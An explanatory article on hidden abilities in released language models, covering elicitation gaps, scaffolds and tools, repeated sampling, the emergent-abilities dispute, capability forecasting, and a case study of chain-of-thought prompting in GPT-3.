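# Hidden abilities in released AI models: how better prompts, scaffolds and tools reveal what was already there

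## What it means to say an ability was already in the model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and produces more of it. Developers often do not know everything a model can do when they release it. Months later, someone words a request differently, or connects the model to a program that runs the code it writes, and the unchanged model does well at a task it had seemed unable to do. Researchers use *elicitation* to mean any effort to get a trained model to perform a task as well as it can. How much ability remains to be elicited at release, and how suddenly it can be discovered, matters for AI safety because it affects whether developers can make these systems safe by releasing them gradually and learning from what happens.

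### How a model comes by its abilities

Training begins with text prediction. The network takes in a passage one word at a time and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next word would get a higher probability in a similar passage. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developers have a *base model*. It only continues text, so when given an instruction it may just produce more text in the style of that instruction, as Bowman (2023) pointed out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*.

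Any training after that stage is *post-training*. Developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens or weakens a behaviour according to a score or a human judgement. In *Position*, a paper on AI governance, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note that post-training has become a critical and costly stage in its own right since late 2024.

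Developers aim for some skills, such as programming, but they don't write an ability into a model the way a programmer writes a function, so there is no specification to check the model against. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) proposes a looser substitute, in which a tester names a behaviour the model should show and measures how often it fails to. A single mistake does not count as a bug, because a model learned from data will make some mistakes anyway.

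Developers can forecast a model's abilities only coarsely. Scaling laws, statistical trends relating a model's size, data and training computation to its error in predicting text, let OpenAI estimate an overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of the final model's resources. That error is a poor guide to when a particular skill will appear, and Bowman likened investing in a larger model to buying a mystery box. His chief example is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. People seem to have discovered only after training that it could pick up a practical task from a handful of examples, and only several months after its wide public release that it could reason step by step.

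People find a model's abilities by trying things, and a failed try is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. A model may fail at a task, succeed after the user rewords the request, and then keep succeeding across the whole category of similar tasks. Faults in the test can also cause failures, and a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions will make any model look incompetent.

Chance matters too. A chatbot usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, shows that if a model fails 128 times out of 128, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is still about 3/128, or 2.3%. The paper treats tasks below that line as effectively out of reach. Yet a model with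 a true rate of 2.3% would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred new attempts.

Successes are stronger evidence than failures, but a single success does not prove much because the model may have memorised that answer from its training text.

### Observed, underlying and latent capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Linguists and psychologists call the ability competence and what Kevin does on a given occasion performance. Harding and Sharadin argue that people who test language models often confuse competence with performance, since a prompt is a test condition much like the lighting.

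Suppose Kevin sorts six vases out of ten correctly in a dim storeroom, and nobody has tested him anywhere else. Six out of ten is his *observed capability*, the best performance anyone has so far got from him on the task. In daylight, with a minute to handle each vase, he would get nine. That is his *underlying capability* under those conditions, the best performance he could give within a stated budget of elicitation, whether or not anyone has found the method. The skill that would show only in daylight is a *latent capability*, because it is part of his underlying capability but nobody has observed it. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between his underlying and observed capabilities, here three vases out of ten.

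For a model, let $P(e)$ be its performance on a task under elicitation method $e$. Write $B$ for all the methods that fit the budget and $T$ for those among them that people have tried. Then

$$\text{elicitation gap} = \max_{e \in B} P(e) - \max_{e \in T} P(e).$$

Researchers can look up the best score so far but not the best possible score, because $B$ includes methods that no one has thought of. They therefore learn about a gap only after someone finds a better method, and even then they learn only its minimum size. If a new method within the budget raises a score from 20% to 60%, the gap beforehand was at least 40 points.

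A score can rise without revealing an ability in the model. If Kevin does well in daylight because he has seen these ten vases before and remembers the labels, his score reflects his memory rather than an ability to spot forgeries. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case in which a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The answer is right, but the model has not added anything. They test for this by varying the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. On their account, a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. Success with a prompt that gives away the answer does not meet that standard, however high the score.

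An ability can also be "in" a model in a more literal sense. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to define a capability. The first is by behaviour, as reliable performance over a specified set of inputs. The second is by what the network contains. Under this definition, a model has the capability of addition if any circuit in it (a group of connected units that carries out a computation) can add, even if that circuit is never active. Underlying capability fits the behavioural definition, so a circuit that no practical method could bring into use would not count towards it.

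### The methods of elicitation

Most of the methods are cheap beside the cost of training a model.

- Instructions: the user rewords the request, or spells out what a good answer looks like.
- Worked examples: the user puts a few solved cases into the prompt ahead of the new one, which researchers call few-shot prompting.
- Chain of thought: the model writes out intermediate reasoning steps before its answer, often because the user asked for them.
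- Scaffolds: an engineer puts a program around the model that feeds it information, runs its actions and passes back the results; some benchmarks call this a harness.
- Tools: the model can call on something outside itself, such as a calculator, a search engine or a place to run code.
- Repeated sampling: a tester draws many answers to one question and picks among them by vote or by a check, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct.
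- Light fine-tuning: a developer trains the model a little further on a small set of examples, which changes its weights slightly.

Light fine-tuning is harder to classify as elicitation than the other methods because it changes the model. Researchers include it because they reason that a few examples can't teach a hard skill from nothing, so a large improvement must draw on something the model already had. The limit on how many examples count as "a few" is debatable, which is one reason to state a budget.

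### Why the budget has to be stated

A definition of latent ability needs a limit on the effort used to bring the ability out. Without one, any ability a model could gain through training would count as already there. A network with random weights could become a capable model with enough data and computation, but nobody would say it could write programs before it was trained. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about porcelain could learn to spot forgeries in a few years at a museum, but that doesn't mean they have the ability now.

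Unlimited sampling does the same. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every word at random from its vocabulary. It has some chance of producing any text, including the correct answer to any question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, the chance of a particular ten-word answer is about one in 10<sup>47</sup>. A tester with endless attempts and a perfect checker would eventually find the answer, but almost entirely because of the checker.

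A usable budget therefore sets limits on further training and on the *inference budget*, the computation the model may use on a task when someone runs it. It should also cover the time and skill of the people doing the eliciting. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* includes part of this in its definitions, where a task is feasible for a model if the chance of success is far enough above zero that the model can solve it reliably within a finite amount of computation.

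The budget should also specify whether one success in several attempts is enough. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. Under one set of conditions, it solves nine of the tasks on every attempt. Under another, it solves each of those nine on some attempts, but none of them on all four. The model scores 90% under both conditions if any success counts, but its score falls from 90% to 0% if all four attempts must succeed. The right standard depends on the use. An accountant needs the strict one, whereas for a harmful ability a single success may be cause for concern.

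No single budget is correct, because a hobbyist with a weekend and a government agency with a year will get different things out of the same model. Goemans and colleagues report that developers are moving from asking simply what a model can do to asking what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. The size of the elicitation gap then depends on the actor.

### Revealing an ability and supplying one

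A tool can raise a model's performance without showing that the model already had the ability. If a model can write a correct program but has nowhere to run it, giving it a place to run code lets it deliver finished results, and most of the improvement comes from a skill it already had. By contrast, a model given the password to a bank account can pay bills it could not pay before, but that power comes from access to the account, and any model able to fill in a form would have gained it too.

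Goemans and colleagues make a related distinction when they classify improvements that do not come from a better base model. They call improvements from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompting and narrow fine-tuning *systems gain*, and improvements from extra computation at the time of use *inference gain*. *Asset gain* covers what a model can do once it has resources that its developers and testers lacked, such as classified data or specialised hardware. A model that uses a government's secret list of software flaws to break into a computer is an example of asset gain. Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown flaw with ordinary programmers' tools, so it is a much better candidate for an ability that was already in the model.

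Many tools both add abilities and reveal existing ones. A code interpreter also does exact arithmetic, which the model may do badly unaided, and a search engine supplies facts while revealing whether the model can find and use them. One rough check is to give the same tool to a weaker model. If the weaker model gains nothing, the tool was drawing on something only the stronger model has. If both gain equally, the tool probably supplied the ability itself.

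Elaborate scaffolds also make it less clear what counts as the "model". Harding and Sharadin define it narrowly, as the function that turns a string of word fragments into scores for the next fragment, and treat prompts and sampling rules as conditions of the test. But when a scaffold chains many calls to a model together in complex ways, they prefer to say that the engineers have made a new model. They regard this choice as largely a matter of convention. Under that convention, a high score from an intricate scaffold measures the whole system, and does not show how much of the result is due to the model inside it.

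### Two senses of "overhang"

Many writers call the elicitation gap a *capability overhang*, though the evaluation group METR writes of "elicitation gaps". In March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had. Clark argued that neither OpenAI nor the partners deploying the model knew how far its abilities extended, and that people would find out together over the following years. He added that nobody therefore knew the full range of possible misuse either. Goemans and colleagues (2026) use the term the same way when they urge researchers to forecast the overhang that testing before release will miss.

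OpenAI gave "capability overhang" another meaning in January 2026. Its report to governments, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. To measure that gap, OpenAI compared subscribers on the same paid plan and found that a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user, measured by the text the model generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang slightly differently, as the gap between what the systems can do and the value people get from them. George Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) instead defines it as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

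This is a gap in adoption, which can close without any new discovery if ordinary users copy what heavy users already do. An elicitation gap closes only when somebody discovers a new method, and until then even the heaviest user on OpenAI's chart may not know it. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that its comparison is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the true ceiling of the tools. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the analyst Benedict Evans is sceptical even of the adoption gap, and suspects that talk of it lets the company avoid admitting that many people have found little use for the product. His objection doesn't affect Clark's claim, since a model can have undiscovered abilities whether or not the public wants the ones already known.

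### The question for gradual release

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger systems and correcting problems as they appear in use. The approach is appealing because if each system is only a little more capable than the last, the problems it causes should be only a little worse, and people have time to respond. But the capability people observe depends on the methods they know as well as on the model. Can observed capability jump when the model changes only gradually, or not at all?

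## How observed ability can jump while the model changes gradually

It can, and adding time to the formula for the elicitation gap shows how. Let $M_t$ be the best model available at time $t$, $T_t$ the methods that people have tried on it by then, and $C(M_t, e)$ its performance under method $e$. Observed capability is then

$$O(t) = \max_{e \in T_t} C(M_t, e).$$

If the model stays fixed and someone finds a better method, $T_t$ gains a member and $O$ jumps from the old best score to the new one. Only the model's underlying capability limits the size of that jump.

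If the methods stay fixed and the model improves, a jump is harder to get. Observed ability is the best result from any method, and the maximum of several continuous curves is continuous. So if performance under every method rises smoothly as models get better, observed ability may climb faster when a method that used to fail overtakes the usual one, but it doesn't jump. People see a jump only if the new method's curve is steep, or if the developer releases models so far apart in size that nobody sees the climb between them. Such wide spacing is normal, and Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), gives the example of Google's PaLM models, which had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (weights).

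The two routes can also combine. Suppose five releases score 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28% with the usual method, and would score 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70% with a method nobody has thought of. If someone finds that method after the fifth release, observed capability goes from 28% to 70% in a day, although the model never gained more than 15 points between consecutive releases under either method. Finding it after the second release would have added only three points, because less unseen improvement had built up by then.

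### Errors that multiply

Many tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. At 90% reliability per step, a five-step task succeeds $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 95% of the time. For longer tasks, the success rate rises much more steeply as reliability per step approaches 100%.

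| Reliability per step | 5-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

Someone who tested only the 50-step task would see almost no gain from the first five points of improvement and a large gain from the next four. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the longest task a model can complete with success rate $s$, about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. For a success rate of one half, that is about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

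A prompt can move a model along this curve without changing its weights. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* explains why asking for intermediate steps does this. These models carry no working memory from one word to the next except the text itself. A model that must answer a long multiplication immediately has to do the whole calculation in one go, and often guesses. If it writes out each partial result, it can read that result back, and each step becomes a small problem that it can usually solve. It doesn't do this unprompted because people seldom show their working in the text it learned to imitate. Gwern roughly estimates that getting the same improvement from scale alone, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99%, might take a model more than ten times larger.

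In practice, however, one error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. Without written reasoning, the openly available model Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% reliability per turn, that chance would still have been 86%. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history, the models made more mistakes of their own. Removing earlier turns from the model's view reduced the problem, so a change to the scaffold raised reliability per turn without changing the model.

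The formula $p^n$ can also underestimate the success rate, since a model that corrects its mistakes will do better. The success rate still rises steeply with $p$ as long as some mistakes cause the whole task to fail.

### Many tries at the same task

Repeated sampling reverses the arithmetic, because the model needs only one success. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Therefore

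$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with $p = 0.001$ has a 1% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 63% chance in a thousand. On an ordinary test of a hundred questions with one try each, it would probably score zero. An earlier version with a tenth of its success rate would probably score zero too, so the test would not show the tenfold improvement. A thousand tries per question would show it, because the earlier version would have only a 10% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% for the later one.

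Those thousand tries help only someone who can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run each candidate program against a set of tests, and a mathematician can check each proof with proof-checking software. An intruder doesn't need to build a checker, because the target computer either lets him in or doesn't. But someone who asks for a medical diagnosis a thousand times gets about one correct answer among 999 wrong ones and has no way to pick it out. Taking the most common answer won't help, because the correct one is so rare.

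The checker also has to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every right answer but lets through 1% of wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, the share that are right is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%.$$

Ten out of eleven accepted answers are still wrong. A high pass@$k$ therefore shows usable ability in fields where answers can be checked easily and reliably, but much less elsewhere.

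An average success rate of 0.1% across a benchmark could mean that the model solves every problem about once in a thousand tries, or that it always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the rest. In the second case, extra tries add nothing. A tester has to estimate $p$ separately for each problem to tell the two cases apart.

### Methods that fail on small models

Some methods greatly help a strong model but do nothing for a weaker one, or make it worse. Compounding errors can produce this pattern on their own. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time when it answers a five-step problem directly. If it writes out the steps and gets each one right with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p^5$, which exceeds 10% only when $p$ is above about 63%. Writing out the steps therefore lowers the success rate to 3% when $p$ is 50%, but raises it to 59% when $p$ is 90%.

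*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects real cases in which a method helped only once models were large enough. Chain of thought beat direct answers on maths problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only near 100 billion, although another group soon got the same technique to work in smaller models of a different design. Training a model to write out its working for eight-digit addition began to help at just 40 million parameters. The threshold therefore depends on the task and the kind of model as well as on the method.

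Chain of thought produced a substantial gain in the largest models. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that it raised the share of problems solved to 57% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. A researcher who had tried the method only on small models, which are cheaper to run, would have had good reason to drop it. $T_t$ therefore includes only methods that people have tried on the current model, and a method that failed on last year's model has to be tried again because it may now work.

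Many apparently separate gains may share a cause of this kind. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes an argument by Lu and colleagues that such gains come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from worked examples in the prompt. If they are right, a model that gets better at using examples could improve at many tasks at once.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

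Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They describe dozens of cases in which performance stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, whereas models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. In another test, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design was the reason. PaLM later passed at 540 billion without the design change they had proposed.

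Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring produces much of this pattern. Suppose a model with $N$ parameters has a prediction error of $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ per token (a word or piece of a word), where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative, so that the error falls smoothly as the model grows. Its chance of getting one token right is then $\exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$. If the answer is $L$ tokens long and the scorer gives credit only when all of them are right, then

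$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left[\exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{L}.$$

The formula is again $p^n$, but $p$ is now the chance of getting each token right and $n$ is the number of tokens. As $p$ rises gradually, accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sharp rises in ability can come from the scoring rule, using arithmetic questions with GPT-3 and related models. Rescoring the same answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting turned the sharp rise into a gentle slope. Testing on many more questions showed that even the small models were right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the correct answer exactly. The other counts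 a multiple-choice answer as right only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, so a small rise in that probability can change the score from zero to one. The paper also produced an "emergent" ability in simple image networks by counting only the images that a network reproduced to within a fixed error.

They don't claim that real emergence is impossible, only that some reported cases are products of the measurement.

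Wei replies that people often want complete success. Someone who asks for 15 plus 23 needs 38, so partial credit for 37 is no use to them. Similarly, an attacker who completes four of the five steps needed to enter a network is still outside. Boaz Barak makes a similar point in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023). An athlete's jump gets higher gradually as she trains, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises suddenly. He adds that people often cannot break a real task into steps before they have solved it, so they may not know which gradual improvement to watch.

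On this view, the underlying change may be smooth, but the jump still matters. That seems right for observed capability. What a model can accomplish for a user depends on the tasks it finishes, so a sharp rise in finished tasks changes what people can do with it.

Later work found jumps that finer scoring did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability they assigned to the correct option, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Performance still stayed flat until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, then improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

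Luck in training may explain part of the remainder. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small networks trained on addition from different random starting points and found that their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that models can acquire the same ability at very different moments in training, with larger models doing so earlier on average. Progress averaged over many runs can therefore look gradual even if each run improves suddenly. A developer who trains a very large model only once doesn't see that average.

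### Forecasting a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues' result is more useful for giving warning. If a smooth quantity lies behind a sudden gain, testers may be able to follow it and see the gain coming. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to do this for models that still performed at chance. They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training and fine-tuned each on varying amounts of data for a task. The more data they used, the weaker the version at which performance began to rise above chance. They then fitted the curve

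$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + C,$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples, $E$ is the text-prediction error at which the ability appears, and $k$, $a$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the data. By extending the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, they estimated when a larger model would manage the task without fine-tuning.

The estimates were close on all four benchmarks, but the method could not predict far ahead. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked for models trained with about four times as much computation, and on the other two only about twice as much. The researchers cite OpenAI forecasts that reached a thousand times ahead, but on tasks where smaller models had already begun to succeed. They also do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a new ability or brings out one the model already has. If it brings out an existing ability, their method would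 be measuring an elicitation gap as well as predicting the next model.

Forecasts that simply extend a trend are often unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance was erratic, showed no trend, got worse with scale or rose suddenly.

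In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for weaker signs of ability than a correct answer. They give a model a solution written by an expert and record how highly it ranks each successive token. A model that cannot yet solve the problem may still rank the crucial steps highly when given the steps before them. Measures built this way predicted accuracy across an 18-fold increase in training computation with about half the error of existing methods. They can detect partial ability without a good prompt, but a person or another model must first write the solution.

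Changes inside the network can also show that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for a component that attends to the previous token. The time it formed predicted almost exactly the order in which the models learned to continue repeated patterns, typically with about 15% of training still to go before the ability appeared. This is a single-author preprint on small models, and the approach requires researchers to know which internal component comes before the ability.

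All this work forecasts how models will perform with existing methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) comes closest to forecasting the most a model can do, because it estimates the upper range of scores that models reach after post-training. But that range still reflects techniques people have already used, so an estimate made before anyone tried chain of thought could not have included the gains from it.

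### The size and timing of discoveries

The formula for $O(t)$ allows jumps, but how common they are depends on how often people find new methods and how much each one adds. A gain of forty points in a year would look like steady progress if it came from twenty discoveries worth two points each, but like a sudden jump if it came from one. To compare gains across tasks, researchers sometimes convert them into the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement.

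The timing of discoveries also matters. If a developer's testers find a method before release, the public gets the stronger system from the start and sees no later jump from that method. If a user finds it a year after release, everyone with access to the model can gain the ability within days. Determining which case is typical requires evidence of what people have found in models after release and how long it took them, because the algebra and the forecasts can't provide the answer.

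## Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

The best-known discovery of this kind concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020. Within weeks of getting access, users found that it could solve arithmetic problems it normally failed if they led it through the steps. Academic papers made the method widely known about a year and a half later. In 2022, researchers tested the original model and measured how much the method improved its scores.

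### From a game to the research literature

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes arithmetic tests in which OpenAI's researchers put solved problems in the prompt and asked for the answer to a new one. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, added and subtracted two-digit numbers reliably but multiplied them correctly only 29.2% of the time. The paper calls multiplication an especially computationally intensive operation, and a reader could fairly have concluded that two-digit multiplication was near the limit of the model's ability.

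In the text adventure game AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. One setting, Dragon, ran on GPT-3. According to Gwern, players and early users of OpenAI's API (the service through which programmers send text to a model) found in July 2020 that GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems when asked directly, but could solve them inside a story. They wrote a conversation with a fictional character and got the character to work through the problem one step at a time. Finding prompts that worked took patience, and some players who tried to repeat the best results got only confused text.

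Researchers had already trained models to write out their reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trace the idea to a 2017 project that trained a model to explain its solutions to maths problems in ordinary language. That approach needed a large collection of written explanations, whereas the players got the same behaviour from an already trained model using only prompts.

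*Show Your Work*, published by Maxwell Nye and colleagues in December 2021, was the first of the well-known academic papers on the method. They called the written working a "scratchpad". One of their tasks was to find the value of a polynomial, such as $2x^2 - 3x + 5$ when $x$ is 4. They showed a 137-billion-parameter model four examples worked out term by term, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 more. Both models did significantly better with the scratchpad than when they answered at once. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that the scratchpad work focused on computer programs.

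In January 2022, Wei and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary word problems and named it chain-of-thought prompting. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and put them before each new question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each, and the example explains that two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is eleven. A standard prompt would give only the answer, eleven. Without any fine-tuning, the worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives "only a lower bound" on what large models can do.

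Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the worked examples with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step". They point out that the earlier chain-of-thought paper had not reported scores for prompts without examples, because researchers assumed that such hard tasks needed them. Reynolds and McDonell had already used a similar sentence in 2021, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", on a simple arithmetic problem, but they had not measured its effect across a range of tasks.

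### Why the method took so long to spread

The first discovery came only weeks after outsiders could use the model, sooner than the several months that Bowman gave. The scratchpad paper appeared 17 months after that discovery, the paper that gave the method its usual name appeared after 18 months, and the one-sentence version appeared after 22. During that time, GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the method openly and other groups rediscovered it.

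One objection is that nothing much delayed the method. On this view, people inside the AI companies had often discussed asking a model to show its working, which is an obvious thing to try on a maths problem. The method became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and it would not have spread much sooner even if every researcher had read about AI Dungeon in 2020.

Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Wei and colleagues found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. In 2020, few people outside the large laboratories could use a model large enough for the method to help.

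The objection explains why people were slow to adopt the method, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-3 could already benefit from it in 2020. Answering that requires scores from the original model. The delay of a year and a half applies only to public knowledge, because the public record can't show what the companies knew privately.

### The scores of the original model

Kojima and colleagues queried the model twice for each question. They first sent the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then sent all of that text back with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" added at the end, and took the first number in the model's reply as its answer. For comparison, they also tested the model without the reasoning step, putting "The answer (arabic numerals) is" directly after the question. The model always chose its most probable next token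 instead of sampling at random.

The result most accounts repeat comes from MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems. The added sentence raised the score from 17.7% to 78.7%, but the model tested was text-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. An appendix gives the scores for the original GPT-3 and for text-davinci-001, an earlier instruction-following model.

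| Prompt | Three smaller GPT-3 versions | Original GPT-3, 175 billion | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3–2.0% | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 4.0–5.2% | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 1.7–2.3% | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples with worked steps | 1.8–6.3% | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

The original model could therefore do much better than the standard tests suggested. Worked examples raised its score from 8.1% to 44.3%. With 600 problems, the margin of error on the higher score is about four points either way. Kojima and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2022 on the model that OpenAI's API listed as "davinci". Outsiders could not inspect its weights, but it was presumably the same model OpenAI had offered since 2020. If so, it had this ability for nearly two years before the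 tests.

The objection is partly right. GPT-3 had a large hidden ability in 2020, but even with worked examples it failed more than half of these school arithmetic problems, down from nine in ten. That made it too unreliable to be useful for them. By 2022, a model given the same examples was right 93% of the time, so people had a much better reason to use the examples.

The best prompt also changed from model to model. Worked examples scored 25 points higher than the single sentence on the original GPT-3, but 11 points lower on text-davinci-001. A tester who chose worked examples because they suited the older model would have underestimated the newer one.

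### How much came from the prompt

Both the prompt and the model changed between the scores of 8.1% and 93.0%, so the rise can't be attributed to chain-of-thought prompting alone. Comparing the four scores for prompts with eight examples makes it possible to separate the two effects.

| | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 8.1% | 33.7% | 25.6 points |
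| Worked steps | 44.3% | 93.0% | 48.7 points |
| Gain from the prompt | 36.2 points | 59.3 points | |

The total rise is 84.9 points. Changing the prompt first adds 36.2 points, and switching to the newer model then adds the remaining 48.7. In the reverse order, the model adds 25.6 points and the prompt adds 59.3. The prompt therefore accounts for 43% to 70% of the rise, depending on the order. The two changes made separately add a total of 61.8 points, so the other 23.1 appear only when both are present.

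Only the 36.2-point gain counts as ability that the original GPT-3 already had but a standard prompt didn't reveal. The difference between the models is even clearer with the single sentence, which added 61 points to text-davinci-002's score but less than 16 to the original's. Citing the 61-point gain as evidence of hidden ability in the 2020 model overstates the sentence's effect on that model almost fourfold.

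The newer model, text-davinci-002, may also have differed from the original GPT-3 in more than one way. OpenAI had not published the newer model's size, so researchers could only guess that it matched the original, and it may have had a different base model as well as extra fine-tuning. Kojima and colleagues report that its fine-tuning data ran to June 2021, almost a year after the AI Dungeon discovery, so some of that data could have contained step-by-step solutions. They thought it unlikely that the model had simply memorised what to do, since OpenAI's published description of its training data for such models mentions no special preparation for multi-step reasoning. Still, the original GPT-3 is the clearer example of a hidden ability, because OpenAI trained it before anyone had discovered the trick.

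### Did the worked examples teach the method?

The smaller versions of GPT-3 help to rule out the possibility that the worked examples supplied the ability rather than revealed it. The examples demonstrate a method as well as prompting the model to use one, but the smaller models received the same eight and scored between 1.8% and 6.3%, about the same as when the examples gave only answers. If the examples had contained everything needed to solve the problems, the smaller models should have improved too.

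The sentence "Let's think step by step" is even better evidence that the model already had the ability, because it contains no arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 openings on text-davinci-002, and only those that led the model to start working through the problem helped. "First," alone scored 77.3%, almost as high as the full sentence, and "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, both close to the 17.7% that the model got without any opening.

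Some of the reported gains came partly or wholly from how the prompt asked for the answer. One test described four people who each either flip a coin or leave it alone, and asked whether it was still heads up. The step-by-step prompt appeared to raise text-davinci-002's score from 12.8% to 91.4%, but 12.8% is suspiciously low, because guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no question. When the researchers changed the words before the answer from "The answer (Yes or No) is" to "The answer is", the score without reasoning rose to 53.8%, and the score with reasoning was 87.8%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the same change raised the score without reasoning from 12.7% to 54.3%, and the gain from step-by-step reasoning disappeared.

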